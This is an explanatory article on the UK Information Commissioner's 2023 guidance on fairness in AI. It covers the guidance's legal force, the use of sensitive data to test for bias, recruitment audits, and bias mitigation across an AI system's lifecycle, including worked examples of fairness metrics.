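# The UK Information Commissioner's March 2023 guidance on fairness in AI

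## What the ICO changed in March 2023 and what force the guidance has

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. Its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) is its main text on how data protection law applies to artificial intelligence. The first edition came out in July 2020. The edition of 15 March 2023 added a chapter on fairness, which combines new material with older material under a new heading, and a wholly new annex on how unfairness can enter an AI system at each stage of its lifecycle. Neither the chapter nor the annex has the force of law, though the ICO's auditors work from the guidance.

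The law itself consists of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which is the version of the European Union's regulation that Britain kept when it left, and the Data Protection Act 2018. The Act defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes a name on a loan application and the credit score that a model gives the applicant. Article 5(1)(a) of the UK GDPR requires organisations to process such data fairly. This duty is the fairness principle, and most of what the ICO added in 2023 concerns what it requires of people who build or use AI.

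The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. An employer that licenses a CV-screening tool is still responsible for the decisions it makes with the tool. Businesses often overlook this, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). Before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of the risks and how it will address them.

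Two different legal lists of sensitive traits matter here. Special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, get extra protection under the UK GDPR. Protected characteristics, such as sex, race, age and disability, are the traits on which the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination. Sex and age are protected characteristics but not special category data. So a bank can record its customers' sex under the ordinary rules, but it needs a further justification to record their ethnicity.

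Data protection law does not use the term "AI", so no legal duty depends on it and the ICO did not need a precise definition. The ICO uses the term broadly and focuses on machine learning, which builds a statistical model from large amounts of data and then uses the model to classify or predict new cases. Much of the guidance is relevant to a lender that predicts defaults with a simple regression, even if the lender does not call the regression AI.

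### From four parts to a chapter for each principle

The 2020 edition had four parts. The first covered accountability and governance, including impact assessments, and the second covered lawfulness, fairness and transparency. The third covered security and data minimisation, the rule that a controller should use no more data than it needs. The fourth covered individual rights, such as the right to see or correct one's own data. Fairness had no chapter of its own and was covered alongside the legal grounds for processing and statistical accuracy, meaning how often a model's outputs are right.

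In 2023 the ICO rearranged the text around the principles of data protection law. Its reasoning was editorial as much as legal: it expected the technology to force more updates, and the principles gave it a fixed frame to hang them on. The old part on lawfulness, fairness and transparency became four chapters. (The rewrite was not quite thorough. The ICO left a sentence in the introduction telling readers that the guidance has four sections.)

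The table separates old text from new, following the ICO's list of changes. The lengths come from the contents list of the PDF edition.

| Chapter in the 2023 edition | Pages | Where the text came from |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability and governance | 16 | Old chapter, with additions on impact assessments |
| Transparency | 1 | New |
| Lawfulness | 9 | Old text from the split chapter, plus new sections on inferences, affinity groups and special category data |
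| Accuracy and statistical accuracy | 6 | Old text from the split chapter |
| Fairness | 28 | Old text from the split chapter, plus new material |
| Security and data minimisation | 17 | Old chapter, no changes listed |
| Individual rights | 16 | Old chapter, no changes listed |
| Annex A: Fairness in the AI lifecycle | 30 | New |
| Glossary | not counted | Old, with 26 new entries |

Nearly all of the new text is about fairness. The transparency chapter is new in name, but it is only a page long because the ICO had already covered the subject at length in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, published in May 2020 and written with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre. The additions on impact assessments are also short, and they too bear on fairness. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explained in *ICO issues updated guidance on AI and data protection* that controllers should now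 consider "allocative harms", which arise when a system hands out goods or opportunities such as jobs or credit, and representational harms, such as stereotyping a group.

Within the fairness chapter the ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023), the web edition of the same text, lists these subjects as new:

- how data protection law approaches fairness, and which legal provisions are relevant
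- how fairness differs from algorithmic fairness (statistical measures of how a model's results or errors fall across groups), from bias and from discrimination
- how to evaluate fairness, and the trade-offs involved
- the use of personal data to reduce bias
- technical ways of reducing bias in a model
- the link between fairness and decisions that a system takes without meaningful human involvement

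The division between old and new material is less clear than this list suggests. The 2020 edition already had passages on technical ways to reduce discrimination and on using special category data to look for it. In the chapter's best-known example, a bank trains a model to score loan applicants, tests it, and finds that the model gives women lower scores than men. The ICO first published that example in a blog post in June 2019 and included it in both the 2020 and 2023 editions, so it is not evidence of new thinking by the regulator in 2023.

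Annex A is arguably more novel. It follows an AI project from framing the problem to retiring the system, and is the part of the guidance most directly relevant to engineers. The new glossary entries are also useful to them. Many are ordinary machine-learning terms, such as "decision tree", "hyperparameters" and "variance". A few come from the study of bias, such as "redundant encodings", which means information about a trait that remains in other features of the data after the trait itself is deleted.

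### Why the ICO acted, and in what order things happened

The ICO gave three reasons for the update. UK industry had asked it to clarify what fairness requires in AI. In ICO25, its strategic plan, it had committed to helping organisations adopt new technology while protecting people and vulnerable groups, and had named AI-driven discrimination as a risk. It also wanted to support the government's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation.

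The first reason is hard to assess because, in its notice of changes, the ICO did not name any company, sector or trade body behind the requests or describe what they asked for beyond clarity.

The third reason concerns the government's July 2022 policy statement, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, rather than its later AI white paper. The statement contained a set of principles for existing regulators to apply, including one to "embed considerations of fairness into AI". The ICO repeated that phrase in its notice of changes on 15 March 2023, which also referred to the government's "forthcoming White Paper". The government published the white paper two weeks later, on 29 March. Some law-firm summaries wrongly give 29 March as the date of the ICO's update too, which makes the update look like a response to the white paper.

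The government's white paper reduced its principles to five, initially without statutory force, and kept fairness among them. It said AI systems should not undermine the legal rights of people or organisations, discriminate unfairly against individuals, or create unfair market outcomes. It left any further definition to regulators, asking each to work out what fairness means in its own field and to publish descriptions and illustrations for the organisations it oversees. The ICO had already done most of this for data protection before the government formally published the request.

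### "Must", "should" and the auditors

The ICO states that its guidance is not a statutory code. The guidance contains the regulator's interpretation of the law and its recommendations for good practice. The ICO uses "must" for what data protection law already requires and "should" for good practice. A controller that ignores a "should" faces no penalty if it complies with the law in another way.

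The guidance itself creates no duties. A controller that disregards a "must" risks a fine for breaking the UK GDPR, of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO says only that it "generally" uses "must" for legal requirements. Its interpretation does not bind the courts, so a tribunal could decide that a particular "must" overstates the law.

The recommendations probably matter more in practice than the lack of a penalty for not following them suggests. The ICO wrote the guidance partly as a method for its own audits of AI systems, and it lists its auditors among the intended readers. They can carry out off-site checks, on-site tests and interviews, and in some cases they recover and analyse the AI system itself. A controller is free to depart from a recommendation, but if it is audited, the auditors will be familiar with that recommendation, so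 it would do well to have its reasons in writing.

The guidance covers only data protection law, so a lender that satisfies every "must" in it may still breach the Equality Act or financial rules.

### The statutory code that is on its way

British law also provides for codes of practice, which have more force than guidance. Section 124A of the Data Protection Act 2018 (Part 5, *The Information Commissioner*) lets the responsible minister make regulations that require the regulator to write a code on a given kind of processing. Parliament added the section through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and ministers have since used it for AI. According to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*, the government made the regulations on 16 April 2026 and laid them before Parliament on 21 April, and they took effect on 12 May.

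The regulations impose a duty on the ICO but not on businesses. The ICO must prepare a code on processing personal data when developing and using AI and in automated decision-making, and the code must include guidance on children's data. The ICO must first consult the minister and whichever trade associations, members of the public and representative groups it thinks appropriate.

Section 127, also in Part 5, governs the legal weight of statutory codes. Breaking a code does not by itself make anyone liable in court. But the code is admissible as evidence, and courts, tribunals and the regulator, when carrying out its functions, must take into account any relevant provision that was in force at the time. Arnold & Porter expect the AI code to have this weight, as the ICO's codes on children's services and data sharing already do.

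Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, wrote to a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that such codes are "authoritative, non-binding guidance", according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). Arnold & Porter call the code a materially different order of obligation from non-binding guidance. Murray is right that the code will create no new offence or duty, but Arnold & Porter are right that it differs from guidance in a dispute, where a judge will have to consider the code but can ignore the 2023 guidance entirely.

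The difference matters most for the "should" passages. Section 124A defines good practice as whatever the regulator considers desirable, having regard to the interests of the people concerned and others, and this includes more than compliance with the law. If the ICO moves its present recommendations on bias into the code, courts will have to take them into account where relevant, even where they go beyond what the UK GDPR requires.

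Whether it will move them is still open. Murray told the committee that the government had kept the regulations general, without defining AI, so that the ICO could decide the code's contents. The best sign that the code will cover fairness is the ICO's AI and biometrics strategy of June 2025. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reported that the ICO promised in the strategy that the code would give practical guidance on "bias and discrimination", transparency and people's rights.

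The ICO also said then that it would publish the code within a year, but the expected date has repeatedly moved back. In spring 2026, Burges Salmon (2026) still expected publication that year. By August, Arnold & Porter expected the code to take effect no earlier than 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, treats the code as future work. No draft appears to be public as of early December 2026.

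On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, with a board in place of a single commissioner. According to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), the regulator's role, responsibilities and powers stay the same. *AdTech 3.0* appeared under the name "Information Commission's Office", which keeps the initials ICO.

Until the code arrives, the 2023 text seems to remain the regulator's current statement on fairness in AI. It was still online in July 2026, with a notice that the ICO was reviewing it because of the 2025 Act. The ICO's *Technology*, a July 2026 list of guidance in preparation, includes an update on automated decision-making due in winter 2026 but no new edition of the AI guidance. The fairness chapter's section on Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the old rule on decisions made without a human, is already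 out of date because Articles 22A to 22D replaced that rule on 5 February 2026.

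## The legal test of fairness and the use of sensitive data to check for bias

The UK GDPR requires fairness but does not define it. Under the ICO's definition, a controller should use people's data only in ways they would reasonably expect and not in ways that have unjustified adverse effects on them. The ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023), which opens the fairness chapter, applies both requirements to how the controller processes the data and to the outcome for the people concerned.

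A supermarket that sold its loyalty-card records to a life insurer would probably fail the first part of the test, since few shoppers expect their groceries to affect their premiums. A clear notice might help, because what a controller tells people shapes what they expect. Disclosure helps much less with the second part. A lender that explained its model to every applicant could still act unfairly by using it to reject reliable borrowers for no good reason.

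The test concerns "unjustified" adverse effects, so processing that disadvantages someone can still be fair. For example, a bank can defend refusing a loan to someone who cannot repay it. The ICO expects controllers to consider the overall impact of their processing and to show that it is proportionate and justified. If an AI system infers things about people, the controller must also make sure the system is accurate enough and avoids discrimination.

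### From fairness to discrimination

The ICO's most contested claim is that any AI processing of personal data that leads to unjust discrimination breaches the fairness principle. The ICO bases this on the purpose of data protection law, which is to protect people's "rights and freedoms" when organisations process their data. It reads that phrase as including the right to non-discrimination as well as rights over information.

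The next part of the chapter, the ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, gives two more legal grounds for considering discrimination. The first is that controllers must design their systems to address risks to rights and freedoms, and must cover those risks in their impact assessments, so they already have to consider discrimination. The second is a warning in Recital 71 of the UK GDPR that profiling and automated decisions may discriminate. This ground is weaker because recitals explain a law without creating duties of their own.

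The ICO refers to treating groups less favourably "without objective justification", but it does not say exactly when discrimination becomes unjust. It expects to work with other regulators when it has to decide whether an adverse effect is justified.

The ICO also lists eleven sets of legal provisions that contribute to fairness. They do four kinds of work:

- **Planning for harm.** Data protection by design (Article 25) and impact assessments make the controller consider effects on people before it builds the system. Accountability settles who answers for those effects, which is easily lost when many people each play a small part in an AI project.
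- **Limiting the processing.** Most lawful bases require the controller to show that the processing is necessary and that no less intrusive method would reasonably do. Purpose limitation stops it from quietly finding new uses for the data. Data minimisation and storage limitation restrict how much it collects and how long it keeps it.
- **Keeping the data sound.** Out-of-date records lead to wrong inferences, and insecure ones expose people to loss or misuse. The accuracy and security principles deal with these.
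- **Letting people find out and object.** Transparency, individual rights and the safeguards on automated decisions belong here.

The ICO warns that complying with the requirements of a lawful basis does not automatically make the processing fair.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Algorithmic fairness is about comparisons between groups. Fairness in data protection law also covers the relationship between the people in the data and the organisation using it, which usually has more power and information than they do.

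In Annex A, the ICO (2023) illustrates the difference with an example of live facial recognition. A private company runs cameras in a public space and scans thousands of faces a day, indiscriminately, with no impact assessment and without the necessary safeguards. In the ICO's view, the system would not be lawful or fair even if it were equally accurate for every group. The company would still have to justify processing the faces at all, and equal error rates are irrelevant to that justification.

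The ICO treats statistical measures of fairness as useful evidence within a wider assessment. An employer can check whether its software shortlists a disproportionate number of women or men, but the ICO points out that this check does not cover the terms of the job or whether the candidates suit it. Unequal results may even be fairer, as when an aid programme gives more to those who need it most.

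### A separate law from the Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 forbids direct and indirect discrimination by employers and service providers, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The ICO says that complying with either the Act or data protection law does not guarantee compliance with the other, and refers readers to the Equality and Human Rights Commission for advice on the Act.

A system can comply with equality law but breach data protection law, or the reverse. The ICO says a bank's model that gives women lower credit scores "would appear to be discriminatory", but may be lawful under equality law if using it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The bank would still have to show that it used its customers' data fairly. An employer could use a well-documented online test that applicants fully expect, but breach equality law by making no reasonable adjustment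 for a blind candidate.

Equality law also focuses on protected characteristics, while the ICO asks controllers to consider unfair outcomes for other groups too. For example, a model that was needlessly harsh on people who had recently moved house might raise no issue under the Equality Act but could still be unfair under data protection law.

### Should a data protection regulator judge outcomes?

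The ICO had made its claim about unjust discrimination before the 2023 edition, and by 2021 the government was uneasy about it. That September, the government opened a consultation on data protection reform, *Data: a new direction*, which asked, among other things, who should assess whether AI outcomes are fair.

Allen and Masters, two leading equality law barristers, argued that the government's paper conflated "outcome fairness" with non-discrimination in a way that was "simply wrong in law". They feared that organisations would believe they were acting lawfully while breaching the Equality Act. They were criticising the government rather than the ICO, but the same danger exists wherever a second regulator uses the vocabulary of discrimination.

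*Data* (2022), the UK government's response to the consultation, reports that some respondents thought a substantive idea of fair outcomes lay outside the scope of data protection law. Around a third of those who answered the question agreed that developing such an idea within data protection law would pose risks. Respondents also pointed out that AI can produce unfair results from non-personal data, which the ICO does not regulate.

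In *Data*, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group described a "strong and vital relationship" between data protection and preventing discriminatory outcomes, and urged equality groups to respond. The law firm RPC reported in *How is the ICO responding to the UK Government's data strategy?* that the ICO was "deeply concerned" about any change that might remove fairness from the centre of how organisations use personal data.

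The best argument for the ICO's role is probably that it can detect discrimination that the people affected may not notice. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. A rejected applicant who does not know that a model scored her CV is unlikely to bring a discrimination claim, but an ICO auditor can examine the model without waiting for one. However, the committee called the existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator; it did not conclude that the ICO should fill the gap.

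After the 2021 consultation, the UK government reported support for giving the ICO a role alongside sector regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority, but no consensus. It said it did not plan to legislate on fairness in AI. The ICO insists that the two laws are separate, which answers part of Allen and Masters' concern but doesn't help a controller work out where unjust discrimination begins.

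### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To find out whether a system treats religious or ethnic groups differently, a controller generally needs to know which people belong to which group. That means processing special category data. The ICO sets out up to three legal steps:

1. **A lawful basis under Article 6.** Every use of personal data needs one. Legitimate interests is a possible basis for bias testing, provided the controller weighs its own interests against those of the people concerned. The government considered removing this balancing exercise for bias monitoring, but most respondents to the consultation disagreed and it kept the exercise.
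2. **A condition under Article 9.** This applies only to special category data, so a test for bias by age stops at the first step. The boundary can be awkward. Disability, pregnancy and gender reassignment may count as health data, and a record of a civil partnership may indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation.
3. **A condition in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018.** The controller needs this if its Article 9 condition requires a basis in UK law. Explicit consent does not. "Substantial public interest" does, and the controller must then meet one of 23 specific conditions and, in almost all cases, have an appropriate policy document.

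The ICO gives the example of an organisation that uses AI to score CVs. The tool has no information about applicants' religion, but previous jobs and qualifications may act as proxies for it, especially where employers have historically shut certain religious groups out of a profession. The organisation asks a sample of applicants about their beliefs and checks whether the tool gives some groups disproportionately low scores or makes more mistakes about them.

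The organisation relies on substantial public interest, under Article 9(2)(g), for the second step and on paragraph 8 of Schedule 1, the equality-of-opportunity condition, for the third. Paragraph 8 allows a controller to use sensitive data to identify or keep under review whether certain groups have equal opportunity or treatment, in order to promote or maintain that equality. The example does not give an Article 6 basis, so the organisation would have to identify one itself.

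A university researcher who labels faces by race to test whether facial recognition works equally well across ethnic groups creates special category data. The ICO suggests a different condition for this work, the research condition in Article 9(2)(j), with paragraph 4 of Schedule 1. Controllers that want to test with data they already hold must also check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. If they first collected the data by consent, they need fresh consent even if the new purpose is compatible.

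### Where the equality condition stops

Paragraph 8 covers monitoring but not using the same data to make decisions about a particular person. This is a problem when the best remedy for bias is to give the model more information.

The ICO's example is a system that helps to sort job applicants. If the model ignores disability, it might mark an applicant down for a gap in employment caused by illness. Including disability status could make the system fairer, and the ICO notes that it could form part of the reasonable adjustments that the Equality Act requires. But the employer would then be using health data in a decision about an individual. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the employer needs the applicant's explicit consent or a different substantial public interest condition. If no human is meaningfully involved, the rules on solely automated decisions also apply.

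An employer can use paragraph 8 to find out whether its tool disadvantages disabled people, but not to feed disability status into the tool to correct this. It can still retrain the model on more varied data, as the ICO does not class retraining as making a decision about anyone.

### When a model infers sensitive data by accident

A controller may be processing special category data without having collected any. The ICO says this may happen when a model learns to combine features that are sufficiently revealing of someone's religion or health, even if the inference is only an intermediate step towards something else, such as a job score. If the controller profiles people in order to infer such data, the inferences are special category data whether or not they are correct.

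The ICO wants controllers to assess in advance how likely an AI system is to infer special category data, and to monitor for such inferences throughout the system's life. If the system is making them, the controller must have an Article 9 condition, whether it intended the inferences or not. If the controller can't tell, the ICO suggests identifying a condition as a precaution, though the law does not require one.

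This advice can be hard to follow because, as the ICO concedes, a controller may not be able to detect such inferences from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Checking whether a model has in effect inferred people's ethnicity often requires knowing the ethnicity of at least some of them, which brings the controller back to the second step.

### The missing condition for bias testing

One objection to this arrangement is that Parliament did not write any of the Article 9 conditions with AI in mind. The ICO acknowledges that none of them is specifically about assessing and addressing discrimination in AI systems, and that which conditions fit, if any, depends on the circumstances. A cautious company might therefore conclude that it is safer not to test for discrimination.

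Most respondents to the 2021 consultation wanted more legal clarity on this point. Some supported a new condition because paragraph 8 does not cover every kind of sensitive data. Many others warned that a new condition could become a loophole without sufficient safeguards. The UK government accepted both concerns in June 2022. It promised a new condition in Schedule 1 for monitoring and correcting bias in AI, with limits on re-using the data and measures to protect security and privacy.

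That condition does not seem to exist yet. In July 2026, with the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 in force, the ICO's guidance still stated that there was no single condition for this purpose. Existing law permits a good deal of testing, as the CV example shows, so the gap mainly adds doubt and cost rather than preventing testing. It probably affects small firms without specialist lawyers most.

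### What the ICO found in recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that had agreed to be audited and that develop or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. It reported in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) that several had estimated candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking them, and had used the estimates to check their tools for bias.

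The ICO objected on legal and statistical grounds. Data that a company intentionally infers in this way are still special category data, but providers did not always treat them as such or identify a condition for using them. Candidates often did not know that providers were inferring these data. Providers could guess only gender, ethnicity and age, and only in broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", so they could not test for bias against smaller groups or by disability. They generally could not show that the estimates were reliable enough to reveal bias.

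One company inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names and profiles, then let recruiters filter them in or out by those traits. The ICO found this unlikely to be fair or to have an appropriate lawful basis. The company had not tested for bias internally, and the outside firm it used had tested only with artificial data.

The ICO concluded that inferred or estimated data will not be accurate enough for bias monitoring, and that using them for this purpose will not comply with the law. It told providers to collect accurate information lawfully instead. They can do this through an optional survey after the recruitment process, as some already did. The ICO accepts that re-using the equality-monitoring forms of people an employer has hired would be more accurate than guessing, but considers it unlikely to comply with the purpose limitation principle.

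Many providers applied the "four-fifths rule", under which the selection rate for any group must be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The barristers' chambers Cloisters objected in *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report* that the UK does not measure or define equality in this way. Even with good demographic data, a provider could therefore pass its own bias test and still leave its customers exposed to liability under the Equality Act, which is close to what Allen and Masters had feared.

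The auditors made 296 recommendations. Companies fully accepted 97%, partially accepted 3% and rejected none. These results are encouraging, but the companies had volunteered to be audited, and the ICO followed up only with those where significant risks remained.

For its 2026 report on automated hiring, *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers that had agreed to take part. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, many had not fully assessed whether their processing was fair or its outcomes were biased, though a few reviewed outcomes regularly. The ICO stressed that the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation.

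### No known formal action over a biased system

The ICO does not appear to have fined or formally sanctioned any organisation because its AI system was biased. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (March 2026) describes audits, research, guidance and talks with developers, but no penalty for bias. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that in August 2026 the ICO was still urging police forces that use facial recognition to follow its recommendations.

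The ICO's best-known actions involving AI have concerned matters other than bias. The consultancy page GDPRLocal's *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement* says the ICO acted against the facial recognition company Clearview AI and the leisure-centre operator Serco Leisure for using biometric technology without adequate legal grounds. Clearview was still challenging its fine in October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company argues its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, a dispute unrelated to unequal error rates.

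One innocent explanation for the lack of sanctions is that the companies in the 2024 audits agreed to change, which may have achieved more than a long legal fight. But because there have been no penalties, the tribunal that hears appeals against ICO penalties has not had the chance to decide whether unjust discrimination by an AI system breaches the fairness principle.

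## Finding and reducing bias at each stage of an AI system's life

In Annex A, the ICO advises engineers on how to keep an AI system fair. It divides the system's life into eight stages, though it expects teams to move back and forth between them. It also warns that no technique is a "silver bullet". Many of its examples concern lending, so a bank that wants a model to approve or reject loan applications can illustrate all eight stages.

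### Stage 1: framing the problem

The bank wants to lend to creditworthy people, but it cannot observe creditworthiness directly. It has to pick something measurable for the model to predict, known as the target variable, such as whether a borrower misses three payments in the first year. A poor choice can make the model unfair before anyone has collected data. Suppose the bank instead predicts which accounts its staff will pass to debt collectors. If staff have been quicker to refer customers from certain neighbourhoods, the model will partly predict staff habits. The ICO's own example is predictive policing, where models may rely on arrest records that reflect racial bias.

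The range of possible decisions matters too. If the model can only approve or reject a loan, the bank may ignore its terms. The ICO points out that loans on punitive terms may be unsustainable for vulnerable people, yet most fairness statistics would count those approvals as good results.

The ICO advises the bank to consult independent experts and the people its model will affect, or their representatives. Depending on the context, Article 35(9) of the UK GDPR requires controllers to seek the views of those affected as part of an impact assessment. People whom banks have turned down may know why a reliable borrower can look like a bad risk on paper. Consulting them now is useful because the target variable is much easier to change at this stage than after launch.

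### Stage 2: choosing a measure of fairness

Before it processes any personal data, the bank should decide and write down how it will deal with bias. That includes choosing a measure of algorithmic fairness, or fairness metric. The ICO uses loans to explain two such metrics, equal opportunity (which it calls "equality of opportunity") and equalised odds.

Equal opportunity requires that people who will repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Equalised odds requires this as well, and also requires that people who will default have the same chance of approval whatever their group. For groups A and B, the conditions are:

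- P(approved | will repay, A) = P(approved | will repay, B)
- P(approved | will default, A) = P(approved | will default, B)

Equal opportunity is the top line alone, and equalised odds is both lines together. Suppose that 100 people from each group apply:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with a stricter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who will repay | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Repayers approved | 72 (90%) | 45 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
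| People who will default | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Defaulters approved | 4 (20%) | 25 (50%) | 10 (20%) |
| Total approved | 76 | 70 | 55 |

With the original model, equal opportunity holds because the bank approves 90% of repayers in each group. Equalised odds fails because it approves 20% of defaulters in group A but 50% in group B.

The ICO gets equalised odds wrong in Annex A. It defines equal opportunity correctly, then says that equalised odds is stricter because repayers in each group must also have the same chance of being wrongly predicted to default. But equal opportunity already guarantees this, because a model that approves 90% of repayers in each group wrongly rejects the other 10% in each. A bank that followed the ICO's definition literally would therefore conclude that the original model satisfies equalised odds. The ICO left out the condition that defaulters in each group must have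 the same chance of being approved. This condition matters for fairness as well as for the bank's profits, since the original model gives far more people in group B loans that they cannot repay.

If the bank now makes the model stricter, so that it approves only 10 of group B's defaulters, equalised odds holds. But the gap in approval rates grows from 6 percentage points to 21, so the model is further from demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. It would also now fail the four-fifths rule that many recruitment companies use, because group B's approval rate drops from 92% of group A's to 72%.

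A better model would not remove this conflict. If a model approves a share *t* of repayers and a share *f* of defaulters in each group, the gap in approval rates equals (*t* − *f*) multiplied by the difference between the groups' repayment rates. Here the gap is (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.21. It disappears only if both groups repay at the same rate, or if the model approves defaulters as readily as repayers, which would make it useless. The bank could give up equalised odds and approve 31 of group B's defaulters. This would equalise approval rates and keep equal opportunity, but the bank would lend to more people who cannot repay.

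The ICO acknowledges that fairness metrics can be mathematically incompatible. It tells controllers to choose according to their context and objectives, and to document their reasons and the trade-offs. It gives no rule for choosing, which is defensible because the right metric depends on who suffers from each kind of error, but this leaves the hardest part, choosing the metric, to the bank.

### Stages 3 and 4: collecting and preparing the data

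In the ICO's example of a bank whose model gives women lower scores, unbalanced data is one possible cause. If few women applied for loans in the past, the model will mainly fit the patterns that predict whether men repay. The model may then underrate women even if the women in the data repaid more often than the men. The bank can balance the data by adding records of women or removing some records of men.

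Past discrimination in the data needs a different remedy. If a bank's loan officers used to reject women out of prejudice and the model learns from their decisions, adding more records of the same kind will only reinforce the pattern. The bank could remove suspect examples, change the labels on past applications, or adjust how it trains the model.

The ICO also warns of measurement bias, where a feature is less accurate for some groups than others. For example, credit history is less informative about people who have had little access to banks. Aggregation bias arises when a single model or feature groups people who differ in ways that matter, as when a developer puts Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians into one "Christian" category. Collecting more data does not make up for poor data, and the bank should ask outside suppliers how they gathered theirs.

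A further problem is that lenders never find out whether the people they rejected would have repaid. The ICO lists this as a source of sampling bias, but it also makes the fairness metrics harder to use. The worked example assumes that the bank knows which applicants would repay. A real bank cannot count the eight good borrowers in group A whom it turned away, so it cannot calculate equal opportunity from its own loan records.

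A lender can get round this by approving a small random sample of applicants whom the model would reject and seeing who repays. The ICO discusses a similar idea called "exploration", where a system tries options other than its current best guess. Its example is an algorithm that shows job adverts to some people outside the group most likely to click on them. Exploration is riskier in lending, because some of the people in the sample would end up with debts they could not pay.

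The bank can reduce bias before training through pre-processing, which means giving some records more weight, changing labels, or adding or removing examples. Routine data cleaning can introduce bias, for instance when an analyst fills in missing values. Pre-processing requires access to the training data, so a bank that buys a finished model may have to adjust the model's outputs instead or negotiate with the supplier.

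### Stage 5: building the model

Deleting sex from the data does not stop a model from discriminating by sex, because other features can act as proxies for it. The ICO gives the example of a model that recommends whom to make redundant. If more women than men work part-time in the sector and the model uses working hours, it may discriminate against women even if it has no record of anyone's sex. This is more likely with machine learning than with older statistical methods, because machine learning handles more features and finds more complicated combinations of them.

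The ICO recommends a "proxy analysis" of a model's features. If applicants who use capital letters correctly are more likely to repay, a bank's model might penalise people with dyslexia. The bank could drop capitalisation as a feature and lose little. Income would be a harder case, since it may be correlated with sex but also affects whether someone can afford the repayments.

The bank can also reduce bias during training, which the ICO calls in-processing. Training normally minimises prediction errors. The bank can make it minimise a combined quantity instead:

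prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The gap could be the difference in approval rates for applicants who would repay, and λ is a number the bank chooses. A higher λ makes the model narrow the gap even if it makes more mistakes overall. The ICO cautions that a model which looks fair on its training data may not be fair on new data. Some of these methods also need each applicant's protected characteristic when the model is in use, so the bank would be using sensitive data in decisions about individuals, which raises legal difficulties.

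### Stage 6: testing each group separately

An overall error rate can hide poor results for a minority. If a model misjudges 7% of applicants in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and 37% of the rest, its overall error rate is only 10%. The ICO therefore recommends "disaggregated evaluations", which measure performance for each group and, where necessary, for subgroups. A bank that compares men with women, and then Black applicants with white applicants, may still miss discrimination against Black women.

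The ICO says that processing can be fair to most people and still breach the fairness principle if it is unfair to one individual, so good results for groups are not enough. Applicants with unusual circumstances are most at risk because the training data contain few people like them.

Controllers that buy a model should ask the vendor about bias testing or test the model themselves. Evidence from recruitment supports this advice. *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a study of 4 million applications to 150 employers that all used one vendor's tool. The researchers found that the tool increased racial bias and shut the same people out wherever they applied. Fortune (2026) reported that more than a quarter of Black candidates' applications went to positions where the tool's results were unequal enough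 to trigger US federal discrimination scrutiny. An employer that tests the tool can find unequal results among its own applicants, but it cannot tell whether other employers are rejecting the same people.

The ICO's advice on measuring errors at this stage contains another mistake. It tells controllers that they "must" consider the trade-off between "precision (specificity)" and "recall (sensitivity)", but precision and specificity are different things. If a positive result means a prediction that someone will repay, then:

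- precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 72 out of 76 in group A, or 95%
- specificity is the share of defaulters whom the model rejects, which is 16 out of 20, or 80%
- recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of repayers whom the model approves, which is 72 out of 80, or 90%

The ICO then suggests prioritising precision in medical diagnosis "to avoid false negatives", meaning patients whose disease the system misses, but it should have said recall. A cancer test that flagged only the 10 most obvious cases among 100 patients with cancer would have perfect precision and miss 90 people. The guidance's chapter on accuracy defines both terms correctly, so a careful reader could spot the contradiction.

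This mistake and the one about equalised odds appear in the PDF edition of 16 March 2023 (version 2.0.17) and in the newest available copy of the Annex A web page, stored on 2 November 2024. The ICO's fairness chapter still directed readers to the annex in July 2026.

If the bank finds bias in testing, it can go back to an earlier stage or change the finished model's outputs (post-processing). The ICO suggests combining several models whose biases differ. Another common method is to set a different cut-off score for each group, but this means treating applicants with the same score differently because of their group.

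Reducing bias may increase the total number of errors, but if a model does badly on a minority because it has too little data about them, more data can improve both accuracy and fairness. Where the two conflict, the ICO says a controller cannot simply sacrifice fairness for accuracy, since a model may be accurate because it reproduces discrimination.

### Stages 7 and 8: running and retiring the system

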